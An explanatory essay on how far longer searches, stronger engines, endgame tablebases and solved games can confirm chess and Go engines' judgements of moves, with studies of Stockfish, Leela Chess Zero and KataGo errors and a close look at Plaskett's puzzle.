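# Longer search and stronger engines as judges of chess and Go moves

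## How an engine judges a move, and what would make the verdict true

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move and a number for how well each side stands. The strongest engines have outplayed every human for years, and players, commentators and researchers use them as judges. When a website marks a move as a mistake, an engine has searched the position for a while and scored another move higher. Nobody has solved chess or full-sized Go, so there is no known answer to check that verdict against, and the usual check is a longer search or a stronger engine. Two proposals for supervising AI systems, iterated amplification and debate, also rely on extra computation to correct a quick judgement, and the researchers who proposed them compared both to game search.

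### Working backwards from finished games

Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a *game-theoretic value*, the result (win, draw or loss) that follows if both sides play perfectly from there. In principle, one can find this value by starting from finished games, where the rules determine the result, and working backward one move at a time.

An invented game with seven positions shows the method. White moves first, choosing A or B. Black then has two possible replies, each of which ends the game. After A, one reply gives a draw and the other gives White the win. After B, one reply wins for Black and the other wins for White. A perfect Black takes the draw after A and the win after B, so the position after A is a draw and the position after B is a loss for White. White therefore chooses A, and the starting position is a draw. Programmers call this procedure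 minimax because one player always chooses the maximum value and the other the minimum.

A move can keep or lower the value of a position, but it can't raise it, because the value already assumes the best move. In the invented game, A keeps the draw and B turns it into a loss, so only B is a mistake, and there are no grades in between. One contributor to *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, a forum thread on the chess site Lichess, used this strict definition, writing that an error changes the result and asking what result an "inaccuracy" changes.

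For chess positions with up to seven pieces, databases called tablebases store these values. The whole game has too many positions for this to be feasible. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) puts the number of legal positions at roughly 10^43, citing a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. A machine that determined the values of 10^18 positions every second would need about 3 × 10^17 years to finish. Go on a full-size board has even more positions, about 2 × 10^170.

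### Stopping early

An engine therefore looks some way ahead, stops, and uses an estimate, called its *evaluation*, in place of the true result. The oldest kind of evaluation mostly counts the pieces on each side, while modern engines use a neural network. The Chess Programming Wiki notes that the program scores the position that results from a move, not the move itself. The engine then passes the estimates back up the tree just as it would true results.

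Suppose that in the invented game move B also captures Black's most valuable piece. An engine that stops after White's move and counts pieces will choose B. If it searches one move further, it finds Black's winning reply and chooses A. The longer search is right here because it reaches the end of the game. In an ordinary chess position, the longer search also stops before the game ends, but at a later move.

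Stockfish, a free chess engine and by most accounts the strongest, uses *alpha-beta search*. It follows the possible moves to a set depth, counted in single moves by either side, and tracks the result each player can already secure. In the invented game, if it has found that A draws and the first reply it tries to B wins for Black, it can skip the other reply, because B loses and White already has a draw. These cuts save a great deal of work when the search tries good moves first, and the final choice is the same as in a full search to the same depth. Stockfish also uses rules of thumb to shorten lines that look poor, and those cuts can change the choice.

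*Monte Carlo tree search*, or MCTS, builds its tree one position at a time. It is used by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, and by KataGo, an open-source Go engine. Both learned mainly by self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves. For any position, a neural network supplies an evaluation and a *prior*, the probability it gives each move before any search. Each pass starts from the position on the board and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have a high prior, have done well so far or have had few passes. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses that evaluation to update the running average of every position along the path. After the last pass, the engine normally plays the move it has visited most. The tree ends up deep where the priors were high and thin elsewhere, so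 a strong move with a tiny prior may hardly be searched.

In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan suggested treating a statement such as "White can win in 15 moves" as a theorem, with alpha-beta and MCTS as two rival principles of proof. A search that completes the proof by finding a forced checkmate, with every defence answered, produces a *certificate*, a line of play that anyone can replay to confirm the verdict without trusting the engine. Usually neither search finishes the proof, so most verdicts on moves come without a certificate.

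### From a score to the word "mistake"

Chess engines traditionally report evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage worth a pawn and a half. Evaluations now correspond less closely to actual pawns, and Stockfish's documentation defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning. Another unit is the expected score, which *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, defines as the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. The notes also report that, across over 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000, the points those players went on to score follow an S-shaped curve as the engine's evaluation increases.

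Leela's search works with expected scores and converts them into centipawns for display. Chess for All Ages' *Winning Percentage to Centipawns* (2019) gives a formula, already published by two engine competitions, that converts 60% to about +0.93 pawns. Neither kind of number can distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing, since both come out level. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that its networks have predicted the three outcomes separately since July 2019, and gives the example of a game from an engine championship. Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela gave both sides a substantial chance of winning until move 50. The game was drawn, which is consistent with both evaluations.

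None of these numbers is a game-theoretic value, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss. In *Statistical interpretation of search and eval scores*, on the programmers' forum TalkChess, jwes asked how a centipawn score could be a good estimate of such a value. Robert Pope replied that it instead estimates an expected outcome, which depends on who is playing.

Lichess makes the dependence explicit. Its labels start from a Stockfish evaluation, which the site converts into a winning percentage with a curve based on games between players rated 2300:

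Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

Here c is the evaluation in centipawns from the moving player's point of view. The formula converts centipawns to Win% because the same centipawn loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. A drop from 0 to −300 lowers Win% by 25 points, while a drop from +1000 to +700 lowers it by fewer than five, since the game is as good as won either way.

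The site compares the Win% before and after the move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, gives the thresholds as 10 points for an inaccuracy, 20 for a mistake and 30 for a blunder. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) interprets them the same way. The site's code seems to be stricter. A contributor copied an older version into *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, and its cutoffs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apply to the term in the outer brackets of the Win% formula. That term runs from −1 to +1, so a step of 0.1 equals 5 points of Win%, and the labels begin at 5, 10 and 15 points.

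A longer search can change the label a move receives. In an invented example, an engine scores the best move at +150 and the move actually played at −50. A longer search keeps the best move at +150 but raises the played move to +100, which reduces the gap between them from 200 to 50.

| Search | Best move | Played move | Win% lost | Label at 10/20/30 points | Label at 5/10/15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
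| Shorter | +150 (63.5%) | −50 (45.4%) | 18.1 | Inaccuracy | Blunder |
| Longer | +150 (63.5%) | +100 (59.1%) | 4.4 | None (good) | None (good) |

The move is the same in both rows, and so is its game-theoretic value, whatever that may be.

A player described a case of this in another Lichess thread, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* The site's server had scored the position after a rook capture at +8.6, but Stockfish at depth 47 found that the capture forced checkmate in seven moves. Lichess has a separate rule for moves that allow a forced checkmate, and the player noticed that the server would have marked Black's reply as a mistake even if it had been the engine's own first choice. Presumably the server's short search would have found the checkmate only after that reply, and so treated the reply as the move that allowed it.

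Fixing the search depth does not always make results repeatable. A programmer in the TalkChess thread *Calculating accuracy* ran an unchanged script twice, with Stockfish at depth 26, and got different results. Websites also lack a common standard. Lichess tells users whose accuracy score is different on Chess.com that the two sites use different formulas, engines and depths.

### When the reference is an estimate too

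A verdict's *reference* is whatever we check it against. In the table, the reference for the shorter search is the longer one, by which the move was not a mistake. But +100 is an estimate of the same kind as −50. A third search might put the move back at −50, or find that it loses by force, and a fourth might overturn the third. People trust the longest search so far because they assume that more searching brings the estimate closer to the game-theoretic value. This assumption is often reasonable, but another search of the same kind does not test it, because the new verdict depends on the same assumption.

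*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) shows how much engine scores can change with deeper search. Park collected 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero at depth 28, keeping only those whose scores had been fairly stable over the last three depths. About one in six (267) left the 10-centipawn band in a rerun at depths of up to 36. Some of these changes may be too small for most players to care about, but Park had chosen the positions for their apparently stable scores. Leela, a second engine, scored all but one of the 1,661 near equality under a looser tolerance. Agreement between two engines built so differently is better evidence than a rerun of one of them, although they could share an error.

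The other common reference is a stronger engine, but the strongest players have no stronger engine to judge them. In the comments under *Truth From Zero?*, Regan describes analyzing ten games from AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish with ordinary single-core engines. With Stockfish 8 as referee, the match version of Stockfish chose the referee's preferred move 72.1% of the time and AlphaZero only 57.2%, yet AlphaZero had won all ten games. Their average errors were almost equal, at 0.024 and 0.023 of a pawn per move. Regan considered ten hand-picked games too few to prove anything, and remarked that the players were really judging the referees. The agreement figures support his remark, because they partly measure how similar a player is to Stockfish.

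Researchers have come to describe the engine's authority more carefully. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, wrote that engines provide "an authoritative judgement", and ran Stockfish at depth 20 on 270 million positions, which they estimated would take a single machine 50 years. Ten years later, Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish at depth 30 to grade language models' moves. They wrote that engines are not ground truth, because chess remains unsolved, but called the engine a "sufficiently high-resolution ruler".

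Stockfish's scores are accurate enough for this comparison. The measure is the number of centipawns a move loses, capped at 1,000, and an illegal move counts as 1,000. GPT-3.5 lost 808 on average and Leela lost 25, and no plausible error in Stockfish's scores could reverse that order. Averaging over hundreds of positions also helps, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

A single good move is harder to measure. In an example from Pleiss and colleagues, Stockfish rated the Morphy Defence, a standard reply in the Ruy López opening, 13 centipawns worse than its top choice. They call that difference negligible, though their guideline has minor inaccuracies starting at 10. Both moves may lead to a draw with perfect play, in which case the Morphy Defence is not an error at all.

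Hebbar and colleagues excluded 60 of their 325 positions from the scoring of move quality because the move lost between 10 and 20 points of Win%, a range where human annotators routinely disagree with the engine. This protects their results from small errors in Stockfish's scores. But the filter would not remove a position that Stockfish misjudges by several hundred centipawns, and that position would still get a confident label.

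## Endgame tablebases: engine verdicts checked against perfect play

Researchers could detect an error of that size if few enough pieces were on the board. Tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, so researchers can check an engine's move there against perfect play without a second engine. Some simpler games allow a similar check from the first move, because researchers solved them after strong programs for them existed.

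### Working back from checkmate

To solve the ending of White king and rook against Black king, a program lists every legal placement of the three pieces, with each side to move, and marks the positions where Black is in checkmate as lost for Black. It then marks every position from which White can move to one of these as won for White. Next it marks the positions in which every legal Black move leads to a White win as lost for Black. It repeats the last two steps, getting further from checkmate each time, until a round marks no new positions. The remaining positions are draws. In each of them the player to move has no winning move and, unless it is stalemate, has at least one move that doesn't lose.

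Programmers call this retrograde analysis. It is exact because the program tries every legal move and never relies on an evaluation. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables must come first. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but removes a pawn, so the program must solve endings without pawns before those with one pawn, and so on. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. Getting that table right takes 175 eight-piece endings. If the program considered only promotions to a queen, 8 would be enough, but some values would be wrong because players sometimes have to promote to a lesser piece.

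A table is still the output of a program, and bugs in the program can cause errors. One way to find them is to check that each entry agrees with the entries one move away. If the table also stores the distance to the win, false wins that depend only on one another will fail this check. Two people can also build the same table independently and compare results. Ronald de Man, posting on TalkChess as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), built an eight-piece table for four knights against two rooks. Its counts of wins, draws and losses matched those of Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on tablebases for over twenty years.

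### Seven pieces, and part of eight

There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces. A Moscow State University team computed their values on a supercomputer, as *Truth From Zero?* recounts. Bojun Guo and de Man later produced the first free seven-piece tablebases, which revoof announced on Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

There are 3.8 × 10^16 positions with eight pieces, about ninety times as many as with seven. In February 2026 Lichess put online a partial eight-piece tablebase computed by Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. Any capture leads to a seven-piece position whose value is already known, so the program can skip most of the usual preparatory tables. The tablebase covers 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about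 half of those that players reach in practice, since a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and at least one often survives.

syzygy put the size of the complete set at 1.5 to 2 petabytes and doubted that anyone would produce it soon, if ever. The generator runs on ordinary hardware, and the bigger obstacle may be finding someone to store the files.

The fifty-move rule complicates the values. A player can claim a draw when both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some theoretical wins take far longer. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes a 584-move win in the new Lichess tables that exists only if the players ignore the rule. Those tables ignore it too, and count the moves to checkmate or to a winning capture or promotion. The free seven-piece tables count the moves to checkmate, a capture or any pawn move, so they can be used to tell whether a win will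 come in time. The value also depends on how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, so the same arrangement of pieces can be a win in one game and a draw in another.

### Labelling human errors

A tablebase makes the strict definition of a mistake usable. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) wanted millions of correctly labelled human decisions to study when people make mistakes. Engines could have labelled every move in every recorded game, but the researchers rejected them because an engine may prefer one move to another even when both lead to the same result, with perfect play and in practice. Such labels would mix the player's mistakes with the peculiarities of the engine's evaluation.

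"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" uses only positions with at most six pieces and counts a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player would get under perfect play. Removing lost positions, where no blunder is possible, left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments. The paper treats the fifty-move rule's effect on these data as negligible. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

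Anderson and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this definition. A tablebase treats two moves that keep a draw as equal, even when one sets the opponent problems that most people fail to solve. A strong player would want the harder one. An engine's evaluation may reflect that difference, which is a reason to use engines even where the exact value is available. For the same reason, two engines can disagree about such moves without either being wrong about the result.

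### Stockfish and Leela without search

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) of the University of Alberta applied the same definition of a mistake to engines. They generated every legal position in four three-piece and seven four-piece endings, and a 1% sample of positions in six five-piece endings. They left out lost positions and set the fifty-move counter to zero.

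Sadmine and colleagues first tested the engines' networks with no search. For Leela, one can take the move with the highest prior. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions, and they don't explain how they got a move from it; presumably they used the shortest possible search. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela.

These totals mix complete four-piece endings with a small sample of five-piece ones. Adding up the published counts separately gives a different picture:

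| Positions | Stockfish, won | Leela, won | Stockfish, drawn | Leela, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces | 1.57% | 0.93% | 1.36% | 0.81% |
| Five pieces (1% sample) | 1.40% | 1.66% | 2.61% | 1.86% |
| All, with three pieces | 1.47% | 1.32% | 1.67% | 1.07% |

Leela's lead in won positions comes from the four-piece endings. If the researchers had tested all the five-piece positions, these would have far outnumbered the rest and put Stockfish ahead.

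Error rates also varied widely between endings. In drawn positions with queen against rook, Stockfish erred 9.6% of the time and Leela 4.6%. With bishop and knight against a pawn, the rates were 7.5% and 3.55% in drawn positions, and 4.34% and 3.36% in won ones. Both engines had a perfect score in the 106,040 positions with a lone bishop or knight against a bare king, because neither side can lose those.

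Sadmine and colleagues then let the engines search up to 400 nodes in four groups of positions where the two had differed most. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

These results don't measure either engine at full strength. The researchers set Stockfish to an Elo rating (the standard scale of playing strength) of 2850, the highest its rating option allowed. That option weakens the engine, which plays far above 2850 without it, so some of the mistakes may come from the handicap. A search of 400 nodes is also tiny, since Stockfish examines more than that in a fraction of a second. The study is better evidence that a little search helps than of which engine judges endings better.

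### Mistakes that survive a longer search

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, had earlier tested Leela alone, with larger searches. They used complete three-piece and four-piece endings and kept only positions where the player to move could go wrong. They compared two networks, one from early in Leela's training and a much stronger one, and gave each either no search or 400 simulations. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it. Six four-piece endings, with 20.6 million positions between them, were a harder test:

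| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search removed over 98% of the strong network's mistakes. Training mattered even more in this comparison, since the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak network with 400 simulations.

Of the 714 remaining mistakes, 423 came from the ending with one pawn each. With 1,600 simulations, the error rate in that ending fell from about 102 to 15 per million won positions, and from about 62 to 3 per million drawn ones. In the ending with queen against rook, the only mistakes left with 400 simulations were in positions where the win was long, or in drawn positions where the losing move would take many moves to punish.

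Haque and colleagues examined a few of the persistent errors with longer searches. In one position, each side has a single pawn and White wins by pushing it. The network gave this move a slightly higher prior than a king move that only draws (35.6% against 34.8%), so without search Leela would have played it. But the network also evaluated the position after the king move more favourably, and the search chose the king move up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the search tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and the average evaluation of the pawn push jumped. Leela played the pawn push from 2,700 simulations onwards. In another position, with a pawn against a rook, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to switch from a drawing move to a winning one.

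More search eventually corrected both errors, although in the first case a small amount of search gave a worse result than no search. An analyst who stopped at 1,600 simulations would have seen the same verdict as at 400 and 800, and might well have taken this as confirmation.

The test is also lenient because it counts any move that keeps the win as correct, however slow. An engine that shuffled forever between won positions would score 100% and never win a game. Haque and colleagues left open how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule.

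### An exact reference for Go endings

Go has no tablebases, but a program by Müller can solve some endgame puzzles exactly. In these puzzles, stones that neither player can capture divide the board into small separate areas. The program calculates the value of each area, then combines the values to find the best move. Husna and Müller used the program to check KataGo in *Analysing KataGo* (2025), mostly in positions where perfect play leads to a half-point win.

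On 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endings, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the researchers doubled the visits ten times, to 102,400, accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo gave every move a winning chance below 40%, and after 25,600 visits it searched a losing move almost exclusively. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one.

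Twenty-two problems are too few to estimate how often this happens, and mathematicians composed them to be difficult. But they do show that more search won't always reach the right answer, even though it eventually did in Leela's endings. KataGo did better on easier positions. With 500 visits a move, it kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of won positions taken from perfect games.

### Games solved after their programs were strong

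Solving a whole game can also show what earlier programs got right, though how much it shows depends on the kind of solution. A *strong* solution gives the value of every position that can arise. A *weak* solution gives the value of the starting position and a way for each player to secure it, but may leave the values of most other positions unknown.

Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, strongly solved awari, an African board game in which players capture stones from pits. They computed the results of about 889 billion positions, working backwards from the end of the game, in 51 hours on 144 processors. The game is a draw, as people had expected, but some beliefs about the openings were wrong. Players had thought that only one reply to the usual first move avoided a loss, but two others also draw, and some openings thought to be draws lose.

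Romein and Bal then went through the eight games that Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion standard, played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin chose a best move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had expected nearly perfect play. Some errors came from their prepared openings, as early as the third move. Marvin won the last game despite making 13 wrong moves.

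These percentages use a stricter standard than the chess studies do. A move counted as wrong if it gave up even one stone, even if the result of the game didn't change. The original tournament commentary also had errors. According to the database, one of Marvin's moves that it criticized was correct, and the move it recommended instead loses a stone.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) found that checkers is also a draw, as grandmasters had conjectured for decades. Their weak solution joins a backward-built database of all positions with up to ten pieces to a forward search from the opening, which used scores from Chinook, the program that had become stronger than any human. The proof program first treated any score above a threshold as a win and any score below the negative of that threshold as a loss. Once the proof was complete on that assumption, the program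 raised the threshold and proved the positions whose scores no longer counted as wins or losses, repeating this until no part of the proof depended on a score.

*Solving Checkers* (2005), an earlier report on the project by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, says that Chinook's scores were "occasionally wrong" but gives no rate. Most of the computation went into confirming likely wins and losses, even ones that human experts considered decided. The report also shows that an opening called the White Doctor is a draw with perfect play, although Black starts in such a bad position that experts recommend giving up a piece to relieve the pressure. The disadvantage could be real, in that Black has few ways to survive, without changing the result.

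The Othello program Edax has the best record. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) had it evaluate all 2,958,551 relevant positions with 50 empty squares, which are ten moves into the game. Edax spent ten seconds on each position and longer on the close ones. Takizawa then chose 2,587 positions for which Edax's predictions, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw. Exact computation confirmed all 2,587 predictions.

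Edax may still have misjudged some of the three million positions. Takizawa chose fewer than one in a thousand of them, and chose them to make the proof short. Later in the game, at 36 empty squares, predictions from a much shallower search were sometimes wrong. Takizawa also suspected large, systematic errors in Edax's evaluation of lopsided positions that rarely occur in real games. Still, 2,587 correct predictions are impressive evidence for a search that could not reach the end of the game.

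### From small endings to the middlegame

There is a reasonable case that if search removes almost every mistake with four pieces, a long search with thirty pieces may deserve similar confidence. Leela had no special training in queen against rook, and it uses the same network and search throughout the game. Its errors fell by a factor of more than sixty after only 400 simulations, and an analyst at home can easily run millions.

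Game results also suggest that Stockfish plays the endings it reaches well enough without tablebases. In the TalkChess thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Jouni reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tablebases and Stockfish without them. The version without them finished 1.26 Elo points behind, with a margin of error of 1.46, so the tablebases made no clear difference. However, many games are decided before six pieces remain.

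But the result of a four-piece ending is often close enough for the search to reach, and this is the most important difference from a middlegame here. Leela switched to the winning pawn push when its tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and its mistakes with queen against rook persisted where the result was furthest away. A middlegame search seldom reaches a result in any line that matters, so if its estimates share an error, the tree may contain no finished game to correct it.

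An engine's average error also depends on which positions are tested. The Alberta studies used every legal arrangement or a random sample, and many such positions are easy. As syzygy noted in *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), the best move in a random position with many pieces is often a capture that wins material, whereas in real games the pieces usually defend each other. A low average error over millions of positions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the few that people argue over. Husna and Müller write that some five-piece endings are far beyond the ability of even the strongest Leela network with deep search, though they give no figures.

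Some endings from real games are hard to judge. Lichess cites a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw, though its eight-piece ending was a win for White that is tricky even with an engine's help. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes another eight-piece win in which an engine without the larger tables shuffles its pieces for a hundred moves, so a player relying on it might conclude there is no win. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move, a bishop retreat to the corner, in an ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. The new tables confirm their finding.

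Awari offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether a program that plays endings perfectly is also reliable earlier in the game. Marvin and Softwari both had complete databases for positions with up to 34 of the game's 48 stones, so they played those endings perfectly. Before that point, they still chose a wrong move about one time in six, even though their searches could use the databases. The programs date from 2000, so their error rate can't be applied to modern chess engines, but it shows that perfect endgame play doesn't guarantee reliable play earlier.

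## Plaskett's puzzle and other wins that more search can miss

If someone has found a forced checkmate in a position, its value is known without relying on another engine's estimate, even if the position has too many pieces for a tablebase. Plaskett's puzzle, one of the best-known examples, has thirteen pieces, and Leela failed to solve it after a very long search.

### A win that gives up a knight and a queen

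The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen devised Plaskett's puzzle around 1970 as an endgame study, a composed position with a task, here for White to play and win. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several strong grandmasters failed to solve it, but Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, worked it out in the park during a break.

White has a bishop, a knight and two pawns, one of them a step from promotion. Black has two knights, a bishop and four pawns. If White promotes to a queen at once, a black knight attacks the king and the queen together and wins the queen. White instead gives two checks with the knight, then a check with the bishop that lets Black's king capture the knight. White then promotes, and Black still wins the queen. White is left with a king, a bishop and a pawn, but Black's king is trapped at the edge of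 the board. The bishop threatens checkmate from one square after another, and Black twice has to promote a pawn to a knight to prevent it, but eventually runs out of defences.

Van Breukelen had missed one defence, in which Black steps forward with the king to escape the checkmate instead of attacking the queen with the knight. The new queen can't punish this because a black knight on g5 blocks the diagonal it needs. Starting that knight on h8 repairs the study, because this opens the diagonal and the knight can still reach the square from which it attacks king and queen. Some analysts thought the missed defence drew, but in *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) consider the original position still winning for White.

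### What Stockfish and Leela found

Maharaj and colleagues gave the original puzzle to Stockfish 14, and the corrected one to both Stockfish and Leela. They used the engines' default settings and averaged five runs. In the original, at depth 30, Stockfish scored the best move it found for White at −3.62 pawns, and the winning knight check was not among its top five moves. At depth 39, it ranked the knight check first, at +5.44.

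In the corrected version, the checkmate takes 29 single moves, 15 by White and 14 by Black. Stockfish found it at a depth of about 40, after examining nearly 1.9 billion positions. Maharaj and colleagues reported in a 2021 preprint that one such search took 24 minutes on an Intel Core i5 processor. The depth had to exceed the checkmate's length because Stockfish searches less promising moves to a lower depth than the one it reports. The researchers think the bishop check came late in Stockfish's list of moves, since most alternatives leave White with more pieces.

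Leela did not find the checkmate after 60 million nodes. These are its figures for six first moves:

| First move | Prior | Evaluation, in pawns | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight takes pawn | 15.75% | −8.88 | 92.35% |
| Promote to a queen | 13.33% | −5.44 | 1.27% |
| Bishop check | 9.22% | −6.46 | 1.07% |
| Knight check (wins) | 7.40% | −5.61 | 0.36% |
| King to c6 | 7.23% | −5.02 | 2.39% |
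| Promote to a rook | 3.11% | −4.67 | 0.53% |

The winning move received about 216,000 nodes. The preprint gives its share of the search as 7.4%, but that figure is its prior. Over nine tenths of Leela's search went to the pawn capture, which had the worst evaluation of the six moves. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this partly to another network output, an estimate of how much longer the game will last. When every move looks lost, Leela favours the one that should prolong the game, and the pawn capture had the highest estimate.

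The researchers then had the engines search from the position after the knight check. Leela found the checkmate after about 5.5 million nodes, and Stockfish needed around 500 million. Leela could therefore find the win, but from the puzzle's starting position it had searched only 4% of the necessary nodes after the knight check. If that move had kept getting 0.36% of the nodes, Leela would have needed about 1.5 billion in total.

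That would have been a long search for Leela, which examines far fewer positions per second than Stockfish. In a 2021 championship between engines, Leela averaged 140,000 nodes a second and Stockfish 150 million. At those speeds, 1.5 billion nodes would take Leela three hours, while Stockfish's 1.9 billion would take 13 seconds. By the same measure, the researchers had already given Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish. Both engines have improved since, so we can't use these figures to estimate how long today's versions would need.

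### How Leela divides its visits

When a pass through the tree reaches a position that Leela has already examined, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

The terms are:

- **Q** is the average evaluation of the positions examined below the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
- **P** is the move's prior.
- **N** is the number of visits to all the moves in this position together.
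- **n** is the number of visits to this move.
- **c** sets how much weight exploration gets.

Everything after Q is a bonus for moves that Leela has searched little. A move's bonus grows slowly as Leela visits other moves and shrinks each time Leela visits that move.

Suppose c is 2, and a move with a prior of 0.001 has an average evaluation 0.2 below that of the leading move. The leader has taken nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero, and the search visits the other move only when that move's bonus reaches about 0.2. After 10,000 visits, √N is 100. If the move has not been visited, its bonus is 2 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.2, just enough for a first visit. After a million visits, √N is 1,000 and the bonus is 2 / (1 + n), which falls to 0.2 when n is 9, so the move has had about ten of the million visits.

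The engine needs a hundred times as much search to examine the move ten times as often. It would examine the move for the hundredth time after about 100 million total visits and for the thousandth time after about 10 billion.

In practice, Leela gives such a move more visits than this. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) lists its default settings, under which c starts at 1.745 and grows with the number of visits. At a million visits, c is about 14.5, so the move in the example would get around 70 visits instead of ten. Leela also evens out the priors somewhat before using them, which raises the smallest ones. But 70 visits in a million is still very few if the win is many moves deep.

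If one of those visits finds a good continuation, Q rises and the move gets more visits. But the search can miss a winning move that looks bad until near the end of the line. In Plaskett's puzzle, White gives up the knight and then the queen, and the evaluation stays poor until the search finds the full mating sequence. The selection rule also applies at every later move. After Leela had searched 216,000 nodes below the knight check, its main line still had White promoting to a knight on the third move instead of giving the bishop check.

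*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem for strong replies that rarely come up in self-play. If the network gives such a reply a prior near zero, the search needs "an impractical number of simulations" before trying it. The paper's own search algorithm adds some early visits to moves with low priors.

### Why eventual convergence promises little

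The bonus contains √N, which grows without limit, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. Given unlimited time, it will examine every line and find any forced win. Stockfish has a similar guarantee, since its rules for skipping moves stop applying at high enough depths.

However, these guarantees don't limit how long the search will take. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) studied a related selection rule that is certain to settle on the best branch after an initial phase. They warned that this phase "may last very long" and constructed an example in which it does.

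*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extends the argument to the rule that AlphaZero and Leela use. In its example, the search can stop or continue at each step of a chain. With 20 steps, stopping at the first scores 0.95, stopping at the second scores 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, while continuing all the way scores 1. Until the search reaches the final step, continuing scores less than stopping at once, and the scores fall as the search goes deeper. Both choices have equal priors at every step, so the difficulty doesn't come from a low prior.

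For this chain, with c times the prior equal to 2, the paper's formula gives a minimum of 2^256 passes, or about 10^77, before the search reaches the best reward. (The paper states a minimum of 10^200, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms where the formula has base-2 logarithms.) Trying every sequence of choices would take about a million passes.

Orseau and Munos designed the chain to mislead the search, and they note that a program could avoid the bound by never revisiting a finished line. Few chess positions are this deceptive, but a long sacrifice has some of the same structure, and an engine's current evaluation doesn't show how much of the misleading part remains.

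### How often search misses a win

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives a case with a much shorter checkmate. The paper is mainly about Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from heaps and whoever takes the last one wins. AlphaZero-style networks learn Nim badly because a single counter anywhere can reverse the result. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a similar problem, a chess position in which pawn moves act like counters and the right choice depends on who will run out of moves. The network gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But its evaluation already favoured the winning move, and the search corrected the choice after a few nodes.

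Leela also failed in another of Zhou and Riis's positions, from a game between it and Stockfish 12. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a rook move, but Leela had not found the checkmate after more than a million nodes. Zhou and Riis present this as a blind spot of the network, but the rook move had the second-highest prior, at 16.5%, and an evaluation almost equal to that of the network's favourite, so neither number would have kept the search away from it. The search presumably neglected a later move in the line, though they don't report how Leela divided its visits. They also say that alpha-beta search would normally find such a checkmate almost instantly, which is plausible for a line of nine single moves, but they report no test of it.

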